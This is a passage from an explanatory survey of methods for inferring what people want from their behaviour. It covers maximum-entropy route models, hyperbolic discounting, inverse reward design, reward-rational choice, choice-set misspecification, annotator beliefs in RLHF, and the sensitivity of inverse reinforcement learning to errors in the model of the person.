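Different distributions of routes can have the same average. If drivers make two left turns per trip on average, every trip might have two, or half might have none and half four. The researchers derived the rule by choosing, among all the distributions that match the observed averages, the one with the highest entropy. The formula describes this distribution, which adds no preference among routes beyond what the averages require.

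Treating the whole route as the option also makes equally good routes equally likely. Suppose there are three such routes, but two of them start along the same road and divide later. A driver who chose at random at each junction would take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under the maximum-entropy rule, each route has a probability of one third.

To find the weights, a computer compares averages from real trips with the averages the current weights predict. If drivers make one hard left turn per trip and the weights predict two, the computer raises the penalty for hard left turns and tries again. Ziebart and colleagues tested the result on 7,403 trips kept out of training. The most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route on average, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. It matched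 at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the shortest-time route.

Once the imitator's averages match the drivers', it does as well as they do by their own standards, even if the inferred weights are wrong. Suppose the drivers and the imitator both average eight miles of main road and two hard turns per trip. If the drivers judge trips by a weighted sum of these two quantities, both score the same on average, whatever the weights are. The method can therefore copy competent behaviour without identifying what the drivers want.

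The method also misses anything the 22 counts leave out. A driver may avoid a street because he wrongly thinks it is closed, or take the motorway because passengers get suspicious if he doesn't. Both choices would look like tastes in roads. And because the method learns one set of weights for everybody, a driver who loves small streets and one who hates them would both appear to have no strong feelings about them.

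### People with false beliefs and temptations

The taxi model allows only for random mistakes, but many mistakes are systematic. A person who smokes every day may wish to quit, and a method that treats each cigarette as a roughly sensible choice will infer that she wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, into the assumed explanation.

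Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward u that arrives after a delay d has a present value of

u / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the value falls. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, slightly more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. A person who discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger sum and then change her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

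Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a person walking to lunch, who can choose between two identical doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. The shortest way to the café passes the second doughnut shop. Each meal has one value on arrival and another one step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and then −4 (2 in total), and the café meal is worth 4 and then 4 (8 in total). With k = 1 and delays measured in steps, the discounted values are as follows.

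| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the second doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 3 | 0.70 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 4 | 0.53 | 4.00 |
| Café, by the short route | 6 | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| Café, by the long route | 8 | 0.84 | – |

Naomi is what economists call a naive planner, someone who doesn't foresee that her priorities will change. She sets off for the café by the short route, reaches the doughnut shop, and goes in. Sophie has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.53 to her at the start, so she takes the long route and eats at the café.

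To work backwards, the method considers many possible people, each with particular wants, beliefs, discounting, planning style and level of random error. It applies Bayes' rule to all of these at once:

P(person given actions) ∝ P(actions given person) × P(person)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Under this method, Naomi's path implies that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set off towards the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

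Sophie may instead have taken the detour to reach a noodle shop along it, not knowing the shop was closed, and then settled for the café. The method therefore infers a liking for noodles only to the extent that it also infers that she believed the shop was open.

In a third example, someone eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at the café, which she reaches by the same detour Sophie took. A method that allowed only for random error would infer that she prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour suggests she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% said she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split.

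In two other experiments, people judged paths like Naomi's and Sophie's. One group of 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her go to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing either of these things. Without this information, false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better, ranked above temptation both among people and in the model. Temptation explains these paths only if the café's value is within a narrow range.

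The walkers were invented, so these experiments could test only whether the model explains behaviour the way people do. People may agree because they share assumptions about one another, and Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement. Their model also equates what a person prefers with the undiscounted total. Someone who thinks that a craving counts as a want could accept every number in the table and still say that Naomi got what she wanted at the door of the shop.

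A person may also choose badly because she is new in town and hasn't discovered which café she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer can infer a person's reward function while she is still learning. It assumes either that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, or that her choices gradually approach the Boltzmann rule. It proves that some inference methods have guarantees under these assumptions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

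### Designers who forget about lava

Even when an engineer states what she wants by writing a reward function for a robot, some of it may still have to be inferred, because she may not have thought of everything. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. The engineer expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. When the robot encounters lava, it drives straight in, because the reward function contains no penalty for lava.

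The researchers propose to treat the written reward function as evidence of the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to write reward functions that would lead to good results in the world she has in mind:

P(written given intended) ∝ exp(b × V)

V is the intended reward the robot would collect on average if it followed the written reward function in that world, and b sets how good the designer is at her job. Dividing the expression by its sum over every reward function she could have written gives the probability that she would write this one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward function she might have intended.

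That sum takes a great deal of computation, because each term requires working out how the robot would behave under a different reward function. One of the researchers' shortcuts is to work out how the robot would behave under the written function and then treat that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it b times.

Suppose the engineer might have intended a penalty of 10 for crossing the lava, no penalty, or a bonus of 10. Her practice world contains no lava, so the robot would behave the same way there in all three cases. What she wrote therefore leaves the three possibilities as probable as they were before.

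Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing saves time worth three points compared with going round, so that crossing is worth −7, 3 or 13 points. If the three cases are equally likely, the average is 3, and a robot that maximised its expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, so it goes round because it could lose 7 points by crossing.

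In simulations on small grid maps, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward function literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The method did worse when the robot first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to both find a reward function that matched behaviour planned on the classified map and work out how uncertain to be about that function.

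The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold, as the researchers acknowledge. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The method also assumes that designers' errors are random. If the engineer tested her robot in a busy office and never thought about noise, the method would treat the robot's noise there as acceptable to her.

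### Reactions as choices from a set

What a person could have done instead affects what her choice means. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we take her to mean that not all of them are, because she could have said "all". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this idea to many kinds of reaction. They interpret each one as an approximately rational choice from a set of options:

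P(choice c) = exp(b × R(c)) / (sum of exp(b × R(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

R(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c represents. To use the formula, a designer has to specify the options and the behaviour each one represents.

| Reaction | Options the person chose from | Behaviour the reaction stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring one of two paths | The two paths | The path she picked |
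| Demonstrating a task | Every path she could have demonstrated | The path she demonstrated |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | What the robot had done so far, followed by standing still |
| Lining up shoes by the door | Every arrangement she had time to produce | The ways of producing that arrangement |

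Suppose a robot is about to roll across a rug and its owner switches it off. If she minds it crossing the rug, carrying on has a reward of −3 and stopping has a reward of 0, so with b = 1 she would switch it off about 95% of the time. If she doesn't mind, carrying on has a reward of 1, and she would switch it off about 27% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, her switching it off raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or about 78%.

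The options also determine which wants the robot can infer from a reaction. If the owner compares two paths that both reach the kitchen, and only one crosses the rug, her choice is evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not about whether she wants it to go to the kitchen. If she demonstrates a path to the kitchen, she could have gone anywhere, so her demonstration is evidence about both.

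This approach uses information from behaviour that a designer might otherwise ignore, but it assumes that every reaction is a response to the robot's path. The owner may have switched the robot off because her phone rang. If she leaves it running because she is in another room, the formula counts that as a choice to let it continue.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examine what happens when a designer is wrong about the options a person is choosing from. In their example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper and plainer and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

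Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses. On the first, she likes the packaging, so the flashy pack has a reward of 1 and the plain one 0. On the second, she wants value for money, and the rewards are reversed. If she saw both packs and b = 1, she would buy the flashy one with probability 73% on the first hypothesis and 27% on the second, so her purchase favours the first. But if she saw only the flashy pack, the probability is 100% on both, and her purchase is no evidence for either.

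Freedman and colleagues simulated a similar mistake on a grid with a goal square and lava. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot wrongly assumed that she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided lava but didn't reach the goal. As a result, it later earned 0.67 less reward than it would have if it had known which paths she considered. Reaching the goal was worth 2.

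In tests with randomly chosen sets, by contrast, the median loss was zero, because the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The researchers also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose a person would pick A both from A and B and from A, B and C. If she considers two options and the robot assumes three, the robot may do worse than if it assumed the right set. If she considers three and the robot assumes two, the effect is exactly reversed, so the average effect is zero if the two cases are equally common. They may not be, because a designer with a complete list of options will more often overestimate what people notice than underestimate it.

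The worst errors occurred when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and also overlooked some poor options that she did consider. Suppose a shop has only a stale loaf and a mouldy one, and she buys the stale one. A robot that thinks she chose it over two fresh loaves will conclude that she likes stale bread, when in fact she dislikes it. The robot can be sure it is wrong only if she chooses an option it thought she didn't have, such as the mouldy loaf.

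### What a preference between two drives can mean

Even when the options are certain, as when an annotator compares two video clips of a car, an observer has to decide what the annotator is comparing. The standard choice rule requires a score, S, for each clip, and there are at least three accounts of what S measures.

On the standard account, a clip's score is the total reward the car collects during the clip, S = Σ r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. This score leaves out anything that happens after the clip ends. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people instead judge the quality of the car's decisions. They define the score as S = Σ A*(s, a), where A* measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, assuming the car drives perfectly from then on. A* is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones, so a clip's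 score is the negative of its total regret.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect driver with the one the annotator has in mind. Their score is S = Σ Aᵇ(s, a), where Aᵇ is how much better or worse an action is than what she expects the car to do, assuming that it drives as she expects afterwards. (All three accounts usually give later steps less weight.)

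Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 6, and going over the edge is worth −100. If the car goes over with probability p, the cliff road is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is more than 6 only if p is below about 3.6%. Two annotators may both want a quick, safe journey, but one who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects a 10% chance of going over the edge will value it at −1 and prefer the inland road.

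| Account | What an observer would infer if she picks the inland clip |
|---|---|
| Total reward | What happened during the inland clip was more to her liking |
| Regret | She thinks the inland road is better even for a perfect driver |
| Belief about ability | She may want to arrive quickly, but doubts that this car can manage the cliff road |

The difference affects how the trained car behaves. If annotators assume perfect driving and pick the cliff road, a car that learns from them but steers imprecisely may go over. Dandekar and colleagues therefore define an ideal belief for annotators as one that leads to the best system that training could produce from the available pairs of clips. They prove a limit on what a mistaken belief can cost:

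J(trained) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the reward a system can expect to collect. δ is the gap between the annotator's estimate of one action's value and the ideal estimate, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20, and it may well be zero, because a small error often leaves the order of the options unchanged. The proof covers simple cases where each clip shows one action, annotators never choose against their beliefs, and the system learns a separate response for each situation. It does not cover neural networks, where a mistake about one situation can affect behaviour in others.

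In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the system moved at random and how often the simulated annotator expected it to. An annotator with accurate expectations produced the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. At the remaining level, 10%, an annotator who expected no random moves did better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

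Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about a car affect their preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The analysis included 46 people in each group.

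People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more strongly than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we randomly pair people from the two groups, the person who saw the crash will be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe car. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

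The result fits the belief account, but a crash might also make people care more about safety in general. In written comments about the skills the car should learn, the group that had seen the crash sounded more worried about the car's driving. This supports the belief account but doesn't rule out the other explanation. Showing some people a crash by a different car would separate the two better. The researchers also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers people were that confident about.

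If the belief account is right, developers can improve their data by showing annotators what the current system does before asking them to compare clips. Dandekar and colleagues warn that the examples must be representative. A developer who hid the crashes could steer annotators towards whichever preferences the developer wanted.

### What successful prediction shows

The main argument for these models is that they can predict how people will behave in circumstances nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has changed so little that past sales don't show how people would respond to a lower one. In 2022, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used a model of car ownership and trading to estimate what Danes want from cars, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with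 a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The approach also works on a very large scale. The Google Maps route model, which Barnes and colleagues published in 2024, has 360 million parameters. It improved route recommendations, which suggests that it captured a great deal about how people choose routes. But just as the taxi model could imitate drivers well with the wrong weights, a model can recommend better routes without correctly explaining why people choose them, as long as roads and traffic stay much the same.

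A reward function can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what someone wants. Suppose a student dislikes studying, which has a value of −1 to her each evening, but it will help her pass an exam, which has a value of 3. Studying is worth 2 more to her than watching television, so under the standard choice rule with b = 1 she studies on 88% of evenings.

Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit such behaviour by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. In this example, the rewards are −0.13 for studying and −2.13 for television. The difference is again 2, so this reward function also predicts 88%, but it implies that she enjoys studying more than television and does not care about the exam. If the university cancels the exam, the first account predicts that she will study on 27% of evenings, and the second predicts that she will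 still study on 88%.

Observing the person after a change in what studying leads to would distinguish the two accounts, but observing more evenings of the same kind would not. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments can determine her rewards up to a constant, if her actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. They also cite two studies in which researchers estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Accurate predictions of this kind are much better evidence about wants than a close fit to past behaviour, because they rule out accounts that merely redescribe that behaviour.

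The inference still depends on the assumed choice rule. If the student keeps studying after the exam is cancelled, she may enjoy it, or she may be doing it out of habit. Someone who wants a thing and pursues it well would behave the same in every environment as someone who wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. Gillingham and colleagues could in principle check their prediction of car sales by changing the tax, but sales alone could not confirm that people were better off. They also have to assume that people mostly buy the cars that suit them.

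An observer can sometimes be more confident about what people want than about what they believe. In 2025, Axel Anderson and colleagues studied where professional tennis players serve, assuming that a server wants to win the game. The players did not serve in the way that gave them the best chance of winning, and the researchers concluded that the players misjudged their chances. An observer who instead assumed that professionals judge their chances correctly would have to conclude that they wanted something besides winning.

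## When the model of the person is wrong or has to be learned

Anyone who infers wants from behaviour has to assume something about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. No one has such an account, so observers have to work with models that are somewhat wrong. This is tolerable if a small mistake in the model leads to only a small mistake about the want, and researchers have reached very different conclusions about when it does.

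### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an almost perfect model of a person can still lead to a completely wrong conclusion. Suppose Ivan can set a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and an observer sees him choose exactly 1. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which people are somewhat more likely to choose settings they like, and infers that Ivan likes bright light.

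Now suppose that people who like the dark follow the same rule with one exception. They are a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to stop in a band at the bright end of the dial that is one trillionth of the dial's length. They still stop there less than once in a thousand tries, so the observer's model describes them almost perfectly. But if both tastes are equally common, then among people who stop in the band, those who like the dark outnumber the others by hundreds of millions to one.

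Hong and colleagues measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of each choice and the probability the model gives it, averaged over the choices people actually make. If people pick one of two options 73% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.11. In the dimmer example it is about 0.01. Hong and colleagues prove that a case like the dimmer example exists for any assumed model, any set of observations and any divergence above zero, as long as people choose on a continuous scale.

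They acknowledge that the construction is contrived, because it puts the bias exactly where the observation fell and leaves neighbouring settings unaffected. But rating sliders may produce a cruder version of this bias if a score of exactly 50 often comes from people who never moved the slider.

### When a better model gives a better estimate

The error stays bounded if a person's choices vary with her wants in a sufficiently regular way. Let θ stand for how much she likes chocolate. Hong and colleagues require that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, always curves downwards by at least some amount c, a condition called strong log-concavity. Once a rise in θ has made an action less likely, a further rise cannot make it more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because she comes to like chocolate more.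 If the observer's model and her real behaviour both meet this condition, then on average

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the model's divergence, averaged over the situations she meets. If a better model halves D, the limit on the squared error also halves, and the limit on the error itself falls by about 30%.

The condition can fail in very simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Their proof also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, but many may fit equally well.

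The limit can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues show that a mistake about a person's discount factor (the weight she gives to later rewards) raises D by at most a certain multiple of the mistake. But with two actions and rewards of up to 1, if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when it is really 0.97, their formula only limits D to below about 67.

In their experiments, reward errors grew gradually with model errors, with no sign that a small model error could cause a huge reward error. Simulated walkers crossed small grids with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava. On 30% of steps, a walker moved in a direction other than the one it chose. Some walkers underestimated this risk and others gave too little weight to the future, but the observer assumed they had neither bias. The stronger the bias, the worse the observer's estimate of what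 the goal was worth.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the players flew. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for expert pilots might place the pad too near the start. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true person. As they moved the observer's model from an expert pilot towards this program, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

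This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, and someone studying real people would not know which changes bring a model closer to the truth. The observer also had to infer only one number and already knew that the players wanted to land on a pad.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for guarantees that hold whatever the person wants. Suppose a method assumes that people turn their wants into behaviour by rule f, but they really use rule g. A person with reward function R behaves as g(R), and the method searches for a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under f. The method is robust to this mistake if

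f(R′) = g(R) implies that R′ is close enough to R

"Close enough" can mean that the same course of action is best under both R′ and R, or, more strictly, that all possible courses of action fall in the same order under both. Skalse and Abate worked out, for each definition, the ways in which an assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be wrong while R′ is still close enough to R.

| What the observer gets wrong | Is the best course of action still right? | Is the whole ranking still right? |
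|---|---|---|
| How reliably the person chooses what she wants (b) | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of her mistakes, if she still takes the best action most often in every situation | Yes | Not always |
| Her discount factor | Not always | Not always |
| What her actions lead to | Not always | Not always |

A mistake about b is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the inferred rewards. Assuming twice the true b, for example, halves them all. To illustrate the second row, suppose an annotator picks a careful answer 60% of the time, a flattering one 30% and a blunt one 10%. She actually likes the blunt answer more than the flattering one, but she sometimes gives in to flattery. The method wrongly ranks the flattering answer above the blunt one, but correctly infers that she likes the careful answer best.

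The second row doesn't cover someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, because she takes the worse action most often. Skalse and Abate also show that a method assuming people always choose perfectly is not robust to any mistake, so allowing for some random error is an improvement.

### A discount factor that is wrong by one hundredth

Suppose Ruth can take a year-long course that brings a reward u now and a reward v a year later, while skipping it is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the course is worth u + 0.90v to her. She enrols 73% of the time, so under the standard choice rule with b = 1, the course is worth 1 to her. In fact, all of that value comes from enjoying the course now, so u = 1 and v = 0.

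An observer who thinks Ruth's discount factor is 0.91 will look for rewards that satisfy u + 0.91v = 1. Her true rewards do, but so do u = −181 and v = 200, which describe a miserable course with a large payoff. If the observer settles on these and somebody then corrects the discount factor to 0.90, the course appears to be worth −181 + 180 = −1, and the observer advises Ruth to skip a course she enjoys. With larger rewards, an even smaller mistake would have the same effect.

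In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. A distance of 0.5 means that the rankings are more or less unrelated. The standard methods cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one, however small the mistake about the discount factor.

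They prove the same for mistakes about what actions lead to, and illustrate this with a slippery floor. Suppose people who try to go right on ice slide straight right, veer up or veer down, each a third of the time. One skater gets a reward of 1 from every rightward movement. Another gets −1 from going straight and 2 from veering either way. Heading right is worth 1 on average to both, so both do it. An observer who thinks the floor is dry would conclude that both like going straight, even though the second skater dislikes it.

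These are worst cases. If the observer of Ruth's enrolments preferred small rewards, they would infer u to be about 0.55 and v about 0.50. After correcting the discount factor, they would value the course at 0.995, and their advice would not change. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the reward functions that a method considers, but this helps only if the true one is still among them. Some real choices, such as medical training, involve a large sacrifice now for a large benefit later, and a slightly wrong discount factor could matter a great deal for them.

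Skalse and Abate also prove that Boltzmann rationality gives no guarantee even when its predictions are always nearly right. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee might choose tea 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference might choose it 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the model could lead an observer to mistake one for the other. This mistake may matter little to people so close to indifferent, but a distance based on rankings doesn't account for how much they care.

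They criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing the reward numbers directly. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions. The two sets of results are still compatible. A rough model is often enough for an observer who already knows roughly what a person might want, such as landing on a pad somewhere, but a guarantee for every possible set of wants requires getting the discount factor and the consequences of actions exactly right.

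### What a known bias can reveal

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) argues that a biased person can reveal more about what she wants than a rational one. In one of its examples, a walker near a hole could go up for one reward or down for another. Both routes are risky, so a rational walker moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger one. An observer who initially thought either reward was equally likely to be the larger would learn nothing about which it was from the rational walker's move, but could tell from the optimist's.

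This works only if the observer knows she is an optimist. An observer who thought she judged risks accurately might conclude that she hardly minds falling, and lead her along the edge. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred rewards when the model of the person was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

Some biases hide what a person wants even from an observer who knows about the bias. On the grids that Hong and colleagues used, a sufficiently short-sighted walker stops at the nearer point whether the distant goal is worth 2 or 4, so an observer can't tell from her choice which value is right.

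### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn people's biases instead of guessing them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough for this, so every method also needs some judgement about what people wanted.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two ways of learning a person's biases. Both model her planning with a neural network that takes a reward function and outputs behaviour, and both assume she plans the same way across many tasks.

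The first algorithm needs some tasks in which the observer already knows the person's reward function. It trains the network on these tasks to predict her behaviour from her rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and, for each new task, searches for the rewards from which the network would predict what she did.

The second algorithm assumes that people are close to rational, so it doesn't need known rewards. It starts with a network that plans almost perfectly, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour. If somebody consistently did the opposite of what she wanted, the algorithm would start far from the truth and probably get her wants backwards.

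In Shah and colleagues' experiments, learning how a person plans could give better estimates of her rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact calculation with this approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

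In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the model of planning and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Their main tests used a simulated robot arm. For each of 1,280 training tasks, the network received 100 demonstrations and the correct rewards for 10,000 randomly chosen situations. It then had to infer the rewards in new tasks from demonstrations alone.

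In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed reaching towards the goal, without touching the object. An arm trained on the rewards the network inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress.

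The network could also handle demonstrators who reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent. For instance, it could learn that a demonstrator always reached for the mirror image of the goal. This resembles the case of the person who always does the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour alone cannot reveal this, but the training tasks can, because they record both what she did and what she wanted. On the grid tasks that Shah and colleagues used, this approach matched or beat their first algorithm for every type of simulated demonstrator.

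Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the method approaches the best inference possible from the behaviour, provided the network can represent the right answer and the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training data. When behaviour is ambiguous, the method infers an average. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who point at a cup want it filled, and the other 40 want it taken away. If filling the cup is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, the average value is 0.2, and a system that acted on this average would fill everyone's cup.

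The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. In a harder version of the picking task, where demonstrations circled around a wrong position, the trained arm covered 78% of the distance after the full training, but 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. When the labelled situations left gaps, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong places, and the arm went there.

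The demonstrators were programs, so the researchers knew their aims exactly. With real people, someone has to label what they wanted. An experimenter can ask participants to land on a pad and record a safe landing as what they wanted, but a participant may care more about finishing early. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Few would dispute that, but people disagree much more about whether a smoker wants her next cigarette. An observer could learn people's biases from their driving and apply them to smoking, but only by assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both.

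### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods of Shah and Schwarzer assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who is still working out which films she likes. How much an observer can learn about her depends on how her choices improve.

Suppose first that each film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who always recommends what she watched last time will do almost as well as she does. If her choices fall short by a total of 10 over 100 films, the observer's recommendations will fall short by at most 11.

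But the observer cannot learn what she thinks of the films she doesn't choose. If she always watches thrillers, she may dislike everything else or like all films equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can reliably recover her full reward function. The observer would notice the missing information when no thrillers were available.

Now suppose she learns her tastes but keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule, so she still sometimes watches films she likes less. The observer can estimate her rewards by taking the logarithm of how often she watches each kind and subtracting the average of these logarithms. If she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with b = 1 the rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort these figures, but the distortion fades if her estimates improve fast enough. As with the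 optimist at the hole, the observer learns more from her because she doesn't always choose what is best for her.

The outside judgement here is that her choices get better. Someone who smokes once a week in January and every hour by December also experiments at first and then settles on a favourite. A method that assumes this person is learning what they like would infer that they have discovered how much they want to smoke, but they may have become addicted to something they would rather give up.

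### Predictions that do not need the right reward

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an observer can make them without knowing which function is right. This helps with forecasts such as the one about Danish car taxes that Rawat and Rust describe.

Suppose an observer knows that Ruth's discount factor is 0.90 and that b = 1. The course may be worth 1 to her now and nothing later, or it may be worth −179 now and 200 a year later. Both accounts give the course a discounted value of 1 and predict that she enrols 73% of the time. The table compares their predictions if circumstances change.

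| Change | If she enjoys the course (1 now, 0 later) | If it pays off later (−179 now, 200 later) |
|---|---|---|
| She receives a grant worth 1 for enrolling | 88% | 88% |
| Any later benefit shrinks by a tenth | 73% | Almost 0% |
| Any later benefit arrives a year later than before | 73% | Almost 0% |

The accounts agree about the grant because it adds the same known amount to both. This holds more generally. Skalse and Abate show that when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour under Boltzmann rationality, they differ only in how they divide reward between now and later, or between the possible outcomes of an action, and these differences cancel out. Adding the same bonus to both doesn't change these differences, so both reward functions predict the same response to it.

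Predictions also hold if only the person's starting point changes, such as when an observer knows a driver's routes well and the driver sets out from a different street. In general, they don't hold if actions lead to different outcomes, if rewards take a different amount of time to arrive, or if rewards change by a percentage, because the observer would then need to know how large each reward is.

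The prediction about the grant depends on b, although a mistake about b does not affect the ranking of Ruth's options. If b is actually 2, her enrolment rate of 73% means the course is worth only 0.5 to her. The grant then raises its value to 1.5 and her enrolment rate to 95%, not 88%. If Ruth receives the grant in money, the observer also has to know how much money matters to her, and cannot learn this from her enrolments if the course has always cost the same.

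## Rules for deciding which reactions count

An assistant that acts on Ruth's behalf usually has to work out why she values the course, though an observer who only wants to forecast whether she will enrol sometimes doesn't. The assistant needs a rule for deciding which of her reactions express what she wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot derive such a rule from her behaviour alone. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules, which can give different answers about the same person.

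Suppose that every morning Tom asks his phone to block a game after ten at night, and most nights at eleven he asks it to lift the block.

| Rule | What the phone should do at eleven |
|---|---|
| Rely only on choices that stay the same in all circumstances | No answer, because Tom's requests conflict |
| Ignore choices he makes when his judgement is impaired | Keep the block, if a craving counts as an impairment |
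| Look at people whose requests don't change between morning and night | Whatever most of them want, if Tom resembles them |
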